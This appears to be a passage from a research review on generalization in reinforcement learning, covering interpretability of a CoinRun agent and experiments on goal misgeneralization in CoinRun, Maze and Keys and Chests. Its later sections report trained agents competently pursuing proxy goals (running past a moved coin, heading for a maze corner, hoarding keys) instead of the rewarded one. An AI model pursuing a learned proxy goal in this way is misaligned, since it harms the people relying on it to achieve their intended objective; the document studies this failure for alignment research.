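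Researchers can ask more precise questions when they have more control over the environment. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent that trains with varying friction under normal gravity, and with varying gravity under normal friction. A researcher can then test it with both changed at once, or with values outside the training range. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments such as MiniHack, where researchers specify the parts of a level that matter and a generator fills in the rest.

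A high score on unseen Procgen levels is weak evidence of how an agent will behave on a different kind of level. In CoinRun, a method such as UCB-DrAC or IDAAC could raise that score just by making an agent better at running to the right.

In *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained agents on easy CoinRun levels, then moved them to harder ones with new enemies. Their agent learns a model of the game and uses the model's prediction errors to decide whether to adjust the model or add new variables to it. It also trains on the harder levels, so the experiment measures how quickly it adapts rather than how it behaves when it first encounters them. The coin was always at the end of the level, so the experiment can't show whether an agent is heading for the coin or for the right-hand wall.

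## What a CoinRun agent's vision detects

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues examined the activations inside a trained CoinRun network to find which objects in the image affected the agent's actions. They couldn't learn this from the agent's score, which only records whether it reached the coin. They looked for parts of the network that respond to recognizable objects and measured how much each object raised or lowered the value estimate. They then disabled some of these responses by hand and checked whether the agent started dying in the way they predicted.

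### A network simplified for study

The agent played the original CoinRun, in which two painted squares show the character's velocity. One square ranges from black for full speed left to white for full speed right, and the other does the same for down and up. The agent has nine actions, three of which do nothing. Hilton and colleagues trained it with PPO for about 2 billion timesteps, roughly eight times as long as the agents in the original CoinRun experiments. The trained agent fails about 1 level in 200.

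The agent uses an IMPALA network modified to be easier to interpret, without noticeably hurting its play. The modified network has no residual connections, so all information has to pass through every layer. In place of max-pooling, it uses a smoother operation that combines all the activations in each neighbourhood. The network has no memory, so a single image determines both the action probabilities and the value estimate.

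The most important change was to use five convolutional layers instead of twelve. This concentrates the channels that respond to objects in the third layer, 2b, whereas networks with more layers spread them over several and mix them with channels that are harder to interpret. Layer 2b has 32 channels, and each activation in it depends on a patch of 24 by 24 pixels, which is large enough to contain an object and its surroundings but too small to show the layout of the level.

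### Synthetic images that showed nothing

Feature visualization is a common way to find out what a unit in a network responds to. A researcher starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. This works well for GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, but it produced only featureless clouds of colour for the CoinRun network, except in the first layer, which applies its filters directly to the pixels.

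Hilton and colleagues tried many variations, but none noticeably improved the pictures. They shifted the image randomly between adjustments, by larger and smaller amounts, and penalized the extreme colours that tended to fill the middle of the images. They also maximized combinations of channels instead of single ones, and retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork and on images with added noise.

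"Understanding RL Vision" suggests that CoinRun may not require much visual ability. The game draws its objects from a small set of pictures, so a network can recognize a buzzsaw from a few coloured pixels in a particular arrangement. This shortcut works on the game's images, but the network responds unpredictably to others. Feature visualization searches all possible images, nearly all of which look nothing like the game.

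### Dividing the value estimate among activations

Hilton and colleagues therefore turned to images from the game itself, and to attribution, which divides a network's output among its inputs or internal activations. They split the network at layer 2b. If x is the image, A(x) the activations in that layer and F the rest of the calculation, then the value estimate is

V(x) = F(A(x))

A simple attribution method multiplies each activation by the gradient, the rate at which the value estimate changes with that activation. This can mislead when the activation's effect levels off. Suppose the value estimate rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is now 2, the gradient is zero, so the method assigns it zero attribution even though it raised the estimate by 1.

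Integrated gradients, the method that Hilton and colleagues used, avoids this by averaging the gradient as all the activations grow together from zero to their actual values:

attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the way from zero, ∇F is the list of gradients, and ⊙ multiplies each activation by its own average gradient. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the activation, 2, gives the correct contribution of 1.

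The contributions always add up to V(x) − F(0), the difference between the actual value estimate and the estimate with every activation in layer 2b set to zero. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the path, F changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all activations, of the gradient times the activation. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, F(A(x)) − F(0). Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with ten values of α, from 0.1 to 1. They chose zero as the starting point partly because F(0) is of the same order as the agent's average value estimate.

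Hilton and colleagues describe positive attribution as good news and negative attribution as bad news, because a higher value estimate means a better chance of finishing the level. The same method works for the probability of any action. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* applies a "single-step" version to a different type of agent, splitting the score for each action into contributions from the parts of the network.

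### Grouping the attributions by object

Attribution gives one number for each of 32 channels at every position in the layer, which is too many to inspect one by one. But most of the attribution is concentrated in a few of these numbers. In one image, ten position-channel pairs accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution.

Hilton and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization to find the main patterns. They collected a few thousand images, spaced well apart, from the agent's play and made a table of attributions with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. Because the method cannot handle negative numbers, they put the positive and negative attributions in separate rows and removed the minus signs. The factorization approximates every row as a sum of a few shared patterns, in amounts that are never negative. Each pattern is a set of weights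 on the 32 channels, or a direction in activation space.

They also tried factorizing the activations directly. The resulting directions were sensible, but the first four responded mainly to walls, platform edges and the velocity squares. With attributions, the four directions responded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the character or enemies moving right. Attribution favours these objects because it reflects how much a response affects the value estimate as well as how strong the response is.

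Most of the directions put nearly all their weight on one channel, so the factorization largely picked out the most important channels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that single channels are similarly informative in a network that plays that box-pushing puzzle. They were at least as interpretable as features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate activations into simpler parts.

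Hilton and colleagues labeled each direction from the factorization by hand, based on the image patches that produced the strongest response in that direction. Some labels were clear, such as "coin" or "long left-facing wall", but others were ambiguous, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

These labels can be misleading because they are based on the strongest responses, which are not typical. Every example patch for "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" contains a buzzsaw, yet the direction often responds to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby. What a direction responds to can also depend on the position in the image. Hilton and colleagues looked for the strongest example at each position separately and found that the coin direction also responds strongly in the top left corner when the velocity square is white, which means the agent is running right at full speed.

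### Failures and false detections

Hilton and colleagues built an interface that colours each part of the image according to these directions and plays back whole episodes. They used it to examine some of the rare levels that the agent failed, and could usually explain what had gone wrong. They describe three cases:

- A moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the character was in the air. The character drifted too far to the right, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared, it was too late to avoid it.
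- The agent pressed down to delay a jump. Pressing down immediately after up cancels a jump, but it also makes the character step down from a box, and here it stepped onto an enemy.
- The platform on which the character was about to land moved below the visible area. The character then did not move far enough to the right to reach it.

The hidden buzzsaw and the vanished platform show how the agent can fail because it has no memory. Chance also often contributed, because the agent samples its actions and sometimes draws a poor one. These cases are hand-picked, so they do not show how common each cause is.

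To find errors in the value estimate, Hilton and colleagues searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value function had predicted. Two of these moments involved what they call hallucinations, in which the network detected an object that was not there. In one, the coin direction responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, and the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single timestep. In the other, the buzzsaw direction responded to the character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85% for a single timestep. The image also contained a real buzzsaw, but it had less effect.

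Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour. Attribution was less reliable in the buzzsaw case, where most directions had large positive and negative contributions at once and a significant part of the attribution did not fit any direction. Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation but suggested that unusual images may have had little influence on the factorization because every image counted equally.

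### Making the agent blind to one kind of object

A plausible label for a direction does not prove that the agent uses that direction to detect the object, so Hilton and colleagues tested this by editing the network's weights. If the agent uses the buzzsaw direction to detect buzzsaws, removing it should cause more deaths from buzzsaws and leave everything else unchanged.

Let v be the list of 32 channel weights that defines the direction. The matrix

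P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes the part of any set of activations that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Hilton and colleagues multiplied the filters of the next convolutional layer by P, so that those filters no longer respond to anything along v. Since v is close to a single channel, this is nearly the same as setting to zero the 800 weights that connect that channel to the next layer.

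They made one edit for buzzsaws and another for enemies moving left, then ran each agent on 10,000 levels. They also ran the original agent in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws, to measure the effect of complete blindness to them. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by the object the character hit.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
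|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw edit | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy edit | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The buzzsaw edit made deaths from buzzsaws about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other causes of death. The enemy edit was similarly specific, except that it also increased deaths from enemies moving right. Enemies can turn around, so some of these may have been moving left when the character should have avoided them.

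The extra deaths also show that the policy depends on directions that Hilton and colleagues had chosen by their effect on the value estimate. The value estimate plays no direct part in choosing actions, but the edited layer feeds both it and the policy.

The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. Invisible buzzsaws killed the original agent in 32.20% of levels, so the edit produced only about 40% of the deaths that complete blindness would. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% at most before it began to harm the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the interface did not reveal.

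### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable directions only in layer 2b, and only in agents trained on many levels. Layer 2b responds to objects and their positions, which CoinRun's generator varies from level to level. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the earlier layers seem mostly to have memorized colour combinations that identify them. The game's rules are also few and fixed, and the later layers respond to mixtures of objects that are hard to interpret.

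From this they proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, its training data varies enough at that level. A feature here is whatever a channel or direction responds to. Levels of abstraction range from patches of colour to objects to the rules of the game.

The argument for the "only if" part is that people can usually interpret a feature only if it applies to many situations, and training doesn't favor such features when the network can memorize its training data instead. The "if" part is looser, because diversity cannot produce a feature that has no use in the task. But Hilton and colleagues expect that a lack of diversity is usually what prevents general features from forming.

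An agent trained on only 100 levels fits this account. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that it had memorized how many timesteps were left. The directions behind the estimate responded to irrelevant objects in the background. This matches the explanation Raileanu and Fergus later gave for overfitting in Procgen.

To measure the effect, Hilton and colleagues trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers independently judged eight directions per agent without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. They considered whether each direction consistently responded to the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table shows results averaged over the two agents, with the judgements also averaged over the two researchers.

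| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) | Range of the four judgements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20.0 | 3.75–52.5 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 12.8 | 6.25–22.5 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14.4 | 10–21.25 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35.0 | 23.75–45 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68.1 | 53.75–90 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 84.7 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 83.8 | 70–96.25 |

Performance on new levels and the interpretability of features both rise with the number of training levels, but not at the same pace. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, agents complete noticeably more new levels while their features become no easier to interpret. Most of the improvement in interpretability comes between 1,000 and 30,000 levels. Researchers' judgements of interpretability could also differ greatly. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and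 the other only 8.75%.

Hilton and colleagues list two flaws in the method. The researchers could partly guess the number of training levels, because a smooth value estimate suggests there were few. They also stopped collecting judgements once the trend seemed clear, which biases the result towards showing a trend. They call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

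The scoring rule also builds some of the link between interpretability and generalization into the measurement. Researchers marked a feature down if it gave weight to background objects, since these should not matter. But a feature that reliably detects one background object may be easy to understand, and an overfitted agent would be expected to rely on such features.

The failure of feature visualization also complicates the hypothesis. If a lack of visual variety caused the clouds of colour, training on randomly generated artwork should have helped, but it did not. Hilton and colleagues suggest that the relevant measure may be diversity relative to what the task requires. If simple visual shortcuts are still enough for the task, training puts little pressure on the agent to learn anything better, however varied the artwork.

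### Later evidence on diversity

A later study, *Unveiling the Key Features Influencing Game Agents with Different Levels of Robustness* (Santos, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2023), compared a specialized agent with one trained to cope with more varied conditions. It used methods that highlight the parts of the screen that most influence an agent's actions. The highlighted areas were concentrated on game objects for the more general agent and spread across the whole screen for the specialized one. This resembles the contrast between the CoinRun agents trained on many levels and on 100 levels. But the study compared only two agents, and it examined which pixels influence their actions rather than what the channels inside the network detect.

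Research on much simpler networks offers a possible mechanism. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained networks to compress a list of 10,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero, into as few as two and then reconstruct it. Networks trained on few examples gave each one its own place in the compressed space and ignored what the examples had in common. With many examples, the networks instead represented a few of the original 10,000 numbers, which also worked for new examples. With an intermediate number, the networks were harder to interpret and made their largest errors on new examples.

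In a follow-up published with the paper, the independent researcher Adam Jermyn varied how often each number was nonzero. The networks switched to the general solution once each number had been nonzero in roughly ten training examples. This supports the idea that a network learns general features when it has seen each of them often enough in different combinations. It is far from a test of the diversity hypothesis, though, because the networks do not act in a game and the experiments vary the amount of data rather than its kind. Shan Carter and Chris Olah worked on both the paper and the CoinRun study.

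Evidence from image recognition is less favourable. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well people could understand 767 units from nine networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers. When the examples were real photographs, they chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

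The size of the training set made no practical difference to how easy the networks were to understand. Networks first trained on 400 million images were no easier than networks of the same design trained on about 1 million, and none was easier than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

The networks trained on 400 million images did no better than those trained on 1 million, so more diverse data does not always make features more interpretable. The diversity hypothesis could still hold, because 1 million varied photographs may already be diverse enough. In CoinRun, too, the judgements levelled off at about 30,000 levels. Zimmermann and colleagues did not set out to test the hypothesis, which would require varying one kind of diversity at a time while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Their results do support Hilton and colleagues' choice of real game images as examples, because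 synthetic images helped participants no more than real ones in any of the networks.

### Why good news can look like bad news

The sign of an attribution is harder to interpret than its size. Coins usually raise the value estimate and buzzsaws usually lower it, but there are exceptions. In one image, the buzzsaw direction contributed positively at one position and negatively right beside it.

Hilton and colleagues' best guess is that this happens when two things nearly always appear together. Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same total, so training corrects the same errors in either case. In the second network, attribution correctly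 shows that the wall lowers the estimate, even though seeing the wall at the end of a level is a sign that the estimate should rise.

The two networks would give different outputs only if the coin and the wall appeared separately. A coin on its own would add 1 point in one network and 3 in the other. A third network could add 2 points for the wall and nothing for the coin and do just as well in training. The diversity hypothesis implies that training on CoinRun does little to teach a network to treat the coin and the wall as separate signs of success, because the generator never varies one without the other.

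Langosco and colleagues had the same difficulty when they applied a simpler attribution method, based on the gradient at each pixel, to the value function of their own CoinRun agent. Buzzsaws sometimes had positive attribution, so the researchers ignored the sign and used only the size of the attribution, which was larger for the end wall than for the coin. Neel Nanda's list of open problems in interpretability, *200 COP in MI*, proposes building on Hilton and colleagues' techniques to predict how a CoinRun agent will misgeneralize.

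## Moving the reward so that two goals come apart

In 2021, researchers moved CoinRun's coin away from the wall at the end of the level and made similar changes to two other Procgen games. AI safety researchers had already argued on theoretical grounds that a trained agent might keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal.

### From a theory of learned goals to an experiment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, considered what happens if training produces a network that itself searches through possible plans and compares them by some internal measure, which they call the mesa-objective. Training selects the network using a base objective, usually the expected reward in reinforcement learning. Programmers write only the base objective. Any mesa-objective that leads to good results on the training tasks can survive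 training, even if it leads to bad results elsewhere. In that case, Hubinger and colleagues warn, a network's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not".

Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze. Every door in training is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might go to the doors, go to the red objects, or fail to navigate at all.

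Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, the goal that a system's actions appear to serve. Everything has one in a trivial sense. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The idea is useful only when the goal helps predict what the system will do next.

Later in 2019, Hubinger and Matthew Barnett each proposed a simple environment for producing this kind of failure. Hubinger suggested training an agent to reach a marked exit in a maze and then moving the marker. Barnett suggested a maze of keys and chests, in which keys are scarce during training and plentiful afterwards. He compared this to humans evolving a craving for calories, which was useful while food was scarce and became harmful once food was abundant.

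A team that met through the AI Safety Camp, a programme for collaborative research projects, built both environments from Procgen games and added the CoinRun experiment. Jack Koch (under the username jbkjr) and Langosco announced the results on 23 June 2021 in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. The first version of the paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), relies on the behavioural objective, not the mesa-objective.

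The name of the failure changed between versions of the paper. In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues wrote of a "reward-result gap" between what a system is trained for and what it appears to pursue. Hubinger introduced "objective robustness" in 2020, and Koch and colleagues used that term in the earlier version. Langosco and colleagues adopted "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah had proposed, for the 2022 version. They wanted a single term for the phenomenon that readers would not confuse with reward misspecification.

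In reward misspecification, the designers reward the wrong thing, so an agent can score highly while doing something they did not want. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the agent scores poorly on it in a new environment. CoinRun has become a common example of this difference. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses it to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even though it is rewarded if and only if it collects the coin.

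### How to build the test

Langosco and colleagues identify two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new levels; otherwise it memorizes sequences of actions. There must also be a proxy goal that correlates with reward in training but much less in the test.

Procgen's generators already produce varied levels. The experimenter restricts one feature of the training levels, such as the coin's position, so that an agent pursuing a proxy goal earns full or nearly full reward. After training, the experimenter freezes the agent's weights, removes the restriction and watches where the agent goes.

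These conditions make the failure possible but not certain, since the network and training algorithm may happen to favour the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues also point out that the conditions are easy to meet outside games, because almost every realistic task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies.

All the agents used the standard PPO and IMPALA set-up, with no memory component. By default, the team trained each one for 200 million timesteps on 100,000 levels at the hard setting, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds.

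### CoinRun with the coin moved

When the coin is at a random reachable place, the agent still avoids obstacles and enemies but generally runs past the coin to the end of the level. The network that Hilton and colleagues had released for their study of CoinRun vision behaved the same way on the altered levels.

A different change to the game produces a capability failure. In Langosco and colleagues' conference slides, altering the image's contrast makes a CoinRun agent lose its skill.

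To find out how firmly agents hold on to the proxy, the team trained several more, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of its training levels, from none up to about 20%. They measured two outcomes:

- In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level.
- In goal misgeneralization, the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level.

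An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, so a low rate of misgeneralization does not prove that an agent is seeking the coin. The team therefore estimated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin, which gives a baseline for how often an agent that ignores the coin would miss it and reach the end.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels (about 2,000 in a set of 100,000) greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and randomizing it in more levels reduced it further.

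An agent that always runs right still hits the moved coin in roughly half of the altered levels, so by ignoring the coin it would lose only about 1% of the reward available in training. That small loss had a strong effect on what the agents learned. The result is limited, though, because these agents had already trained on levels like those in the test. It shows that a few of the right examples can correct the goal, which helps only if the designers know which feature to vary.

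Agents that had never seen a moved coin misgeneralized slightly less often than the invisible-coin baseline, which suggests that they don't ignore the coin entirely. But the misgeneralization rate includes only runs that reach the end, so it would also fall if agents died more often when the coin was in an unfamiliar place. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), compared how often agents collected the moved coin and found 59.13% for a standard agent and 55.50% for a baseline agent. This suggests that the visible coin attracts a standard agent only weakly, if at all.

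The two versions of the paper also measured capability failure differently. Koch and colleagues describe measuring both outcomes on levels with randomly placed coins. The 2022 version measures capability failure on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end. That rate shows whether an agent learned to play well, but not whether it keeps its skill when the coin moves. The evidence that it does is that it usually still reaches the far wall on the altered levels.

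Langosco and colleagues ran further tests to distinguish running right from heading for the far wall, and found different results for the actor and the critic.

### The same result with another algorithm

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a substantially different agent. They trained it with V-MPO, an alternative to PPO, and used a larger network with a memory component. They tested each trained agent on 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

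They controlled the coin's position more finely than Langosco and colleagues had. They chose a horizontal position in steps of 10% of the level's length and let the coin fall there until it landed on something solid. They could then train agents on coins anywhere in, say, the last fifth of the level and test them on coins spread over a wider range.

Agents trained with the coin fixed at the end of the level again ran to the end and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. Making the coin invisible barely changed their average reward, which suggests that they collected coins only by accident. These agents had a memory and were trained with a different algorithm, so the failure isn't specific to PPO or to networks that process one image at a time.

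Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. This goes further than the 2% result, because these agents had never seen a coin in the first 80% of a level. They could have earned full reward in training by running right for most of the level and looking for a coin only near the end.

One likely reason the agents did not ignore early coins is that the game's image follows the character and shows only part of the level. A coin near the start can look much like a coin near the end, so a network that learns to approach one will tend to approach the other. To ignore early coins, the agent would have to keep track of how far it had come.

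### Cheese in the top-right corner

In the maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner, then tested it on ordinary mazes. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

Going to the corner takes more skill than running right. The walls differ in every maze, so an agent that pressed only up and right would soon get stuck. An agent that reaches an empty corner has found a route through an unfamiliar maze, which is good evidence that it kept its ability to navigate.

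The team then weakened the link between the cheese and the corner by training agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in the top-right corner. They varied the size of that region from 1 to 16, where size 1 means the cheese is always in the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But agents continued to rely on the corner until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since heading for the corner no longer led straight to the cheese.

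A little variation had a much larger effect in CoinRun than in the maze. The two sweeps differ in that the 2% of coins that were moved could lie anywhere in the level, whereas the cheese always stayed within its region during training. An agent that goes towards the corner and then looks for cheese nearby would earn full reward in every training maze with a small region, and would fail only when the cheese was far from the corner.

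Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agents did not learn a similar combination, although their coins also stayed within one region. What the agents see may explain the difference. A maze agent sees the entire maze, including the corner and its own position, so it can easily use location as a cue. A range of reward positions that corrects the goal in one environment may therefore leave the proxy in place in another.

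The team built a second maze in which neither position nor direction could serve as a proxy. The agent had to choose between an object of the right colour and one of the right shape.

### Keys and Chests

In the first two experiments, an agent that pursues the proxy earns full reward throughout training. In Keys and Chests, a game the team built from Heist, the proxy is collecting keys, which earns no reward directly. The agent collects a key by moving onto it and opens a chest by moving onto it while holding a key, which uses up the key. It earns a reward for each chest it opens.

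The training levels have twice as many chests as keys. With five keys and ten chests, for example, the agent can open only five chests. Looking for keys is a good strategy in these levels because there is nearly always a spare chest to open. The test levels reverse the ratio. With ten keys and five chests, the agent needs only five of the keys.

In the test levels, the agent goes out of its way to collect all the keys before it opens the last chest. The detour earns no extra reward and delays the reward for that chest, which lowers its discounted value. Sometimes the agent also spends the rest of the episode trying to collect the key icons at the top right of the screen, which only show how many keys it is carrying.

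Koch and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn such a goal because it gives more frequent feedback than the reward. Agents need keys to open chests, so actions that gain a key tend to precede reward, and training makes those actions more likely.

The keys-and-chests experiment is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than the other two. In CoinRun and Maze, the agent ends up where there is no reward. Here it still opens chests, and its behaviour would also fit a rule to collect every key and then open every chest. That rule would still earn full reward before discounting, as long as time did not run out. Chasing the pictures of keys reduces the agent's reward, but this could reflect a failure to recognize what the pictures are rather than how much the agent values keys.

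### A formal test for goal-directed behaviour

Watching an agent run past a coin leaves some room for interpretation, so the 2022 paper adds a formal definition. It draws on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which describes a system either as a device, by a rule that links inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by a goal that it pursues. Given only the system's behaviour, Bayes' rule yields the probability that each description is correct.

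The definition applies to a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in an episode. It compares two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first line defines the agent mixture, which is a sum over every goal R that the system might have. Each term is the probability that a system pursuing R would produce the trajectory, multiplied by η_agt(R), the probability assigned to R before seeing any behaviour. The second line defines the device mixture in the same way, with a sum over every fixed rule d.

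A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the changed environment, it earns low reward and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories. The second condition means that some goal explains the policy's behaviour better than a fixed rule does.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with four possible moves. They generated four kinds of trajectory with a simple program instead of training a network:

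- In the ordinary case, the goal stays in one place and the path takes the shortest route to it from a random start.
- In goal misgeneralization, the goal moves to a random square, but the path still leads to the old place.
- In capability failure, the path starts at a random square and moves at random for 50 steps. If it happens to cross the one route that the policy has memorized, it follows that route to the goal.
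- In the robust case, the goal moves to a random square and the path takes the shortest route to it.

The agent mixture gave equal weight to every accessible square as a possible goal, and to the intended goal wherever it lay. The devices were simple tables that mapped the type of square directly ahead to the next move. Both mixtures allowed for some random moves. The results table gives negative logarithms, so a lower number means the description makes the path more probable.

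| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For goal misgeneralization, the difference between 30 and 14.1 is 15.9, so the path is e^15.9, or about 8 million, times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. A system with one square as its goal would take an efficient path to that square, whereas a table that looks only at the next square would produce such a path only by luck.

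For capability failure, the device mixture is ahead by 3, a factor of about 20. With equal prior odds, this gives a probability of about 0.05 that the path came from an agent, and rounding in the table can account for the difference from 0.0674. The device mixture's value of 69 is close to the value for 50 random choices among four moves (50 × ln 4, or 69.3), so it captures no real pattern in the path and is ahead only because the agent mixture fits slightly worse.

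The misgeneralizing and robust paths both receive a probability of 0.9999 because both lead efficiently to a particular square. They differ only in reward, so the definition needs both conditions.

The definition separates the cases in the grid test, but the team constructed those cases to be clear. They did not apply the definition to the CoinRun agent, and they say its practical use is limited. Choosing a useful prior over goals is generally hard, and the calculation soon becomes intractable in large, complex environments. The split between agents and devices also does not naturally fit systems made up of several agents. In the Procgen experiments, the proxy goal remains a hypothesis that the team formed by watching the agents and checked with further tests.

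Shah and colleagues' definition applies to any learning system and adds the condition that the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that a little extra tuning would be enough for the model to achieve it. By this standard, a CoinRun agent that can still dodge saws must also be able to learn quickly to fetch a moved coin. The 2% experiment comes close to showing this, but its agents encountered moved coins throughout training rather than in a short period afterwards.

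A simpler measure of coherence can replace the two mixtures when the possible goals are a known set of objects. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, then offered them 276 unfamiliar pairs of objects. They calculated a score for each object for each agent. In 89.73% of the pairs left out of the calculation, they could use the scores to predict correctly which object the agent would reach more often. Training had not required the agents to choose consistently between such objects, so the result supports the assumption that agents can behave as if they had stable goals in unfamiliar levels.

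### The objection that this is ordinary shortcut learning

The experiments can seem to show a familiar problem under a new name. Image classifiers also pick up cues that happen to accompany the right answer in training. Shah and colleagues cite a system for classifying skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. The right-hand side of a CoinRun level could be a similar cue for the agent.

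Both teams acknowledge the connection. Shah and colleagues list the skin-lesion system as a possible case of goal misgeneralization, with detecting rulers as the unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues accept that the training levels in CoinRun and Maze do not determine the intended goal, so failure is unavoidable if the algorithm's biases favour a proxy. Koch and colleagues also anticipate the objection that an agent can't reasonably be expected to single out the coin when nothing in training distinguished it from the end of the level. They reply that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard, and that realistic tasks are likely to contain it too.

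Researchers who test models on unfamiliar data usually record only that performance has dropped. Langosco and colleagues divide these drops into two kinds, and give goal misgeneralization its own name, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that has stopped functioning. They also argue that the two kinds are easier to tell apart in reinforcement learning than in image classification. An agent's capabilities correspond roughly to what it has learned about how the environment works, and its goal to what it treats as rewarding. Capabilities and goals are harder to separate in a classifier that mistakes a ruler for a sign of cancer.

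The objection is right about the cause, since the CoinRun agent relies on a misleading regularity just as the classifier does. But calling this "shortcut learning" is not enough to predict whether the agent will freeze in front of a moved coin or run skilfully past it. The distinction between failures of capability and failures of goal is still not perfectly clean, because one could equally say that the agent lacks the capability to find coins in unfamiliar places. Koch and colleagues consider it more natural to say that the agent's ability to get through levels is robust but its goal is not, because this better describes what it does on the altered levels.

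Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice. The same is true of the three Procgen games, where the team chose the proxy and then built the levels around it. To measure the likelihood directly, Shah and colleagues propose varying each feature that stayed fixed during training and counting how many of these changes lead the agent to pursue the wrong goal.

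## What decides which goal an agent learns

Researchers can count such failures only after training an agent. To predict the failures, they would need to know why training leads to one goal rather than another that earns the same reward.

### Why the two conditions are not enough

Goal misgeneralization requires varied training levels and a proxy goal that fits the reward in training but not afterwards. Both conditions describe only the levels, so a designer can't use them to predict which of two equally rewarded goals an agent will learn.

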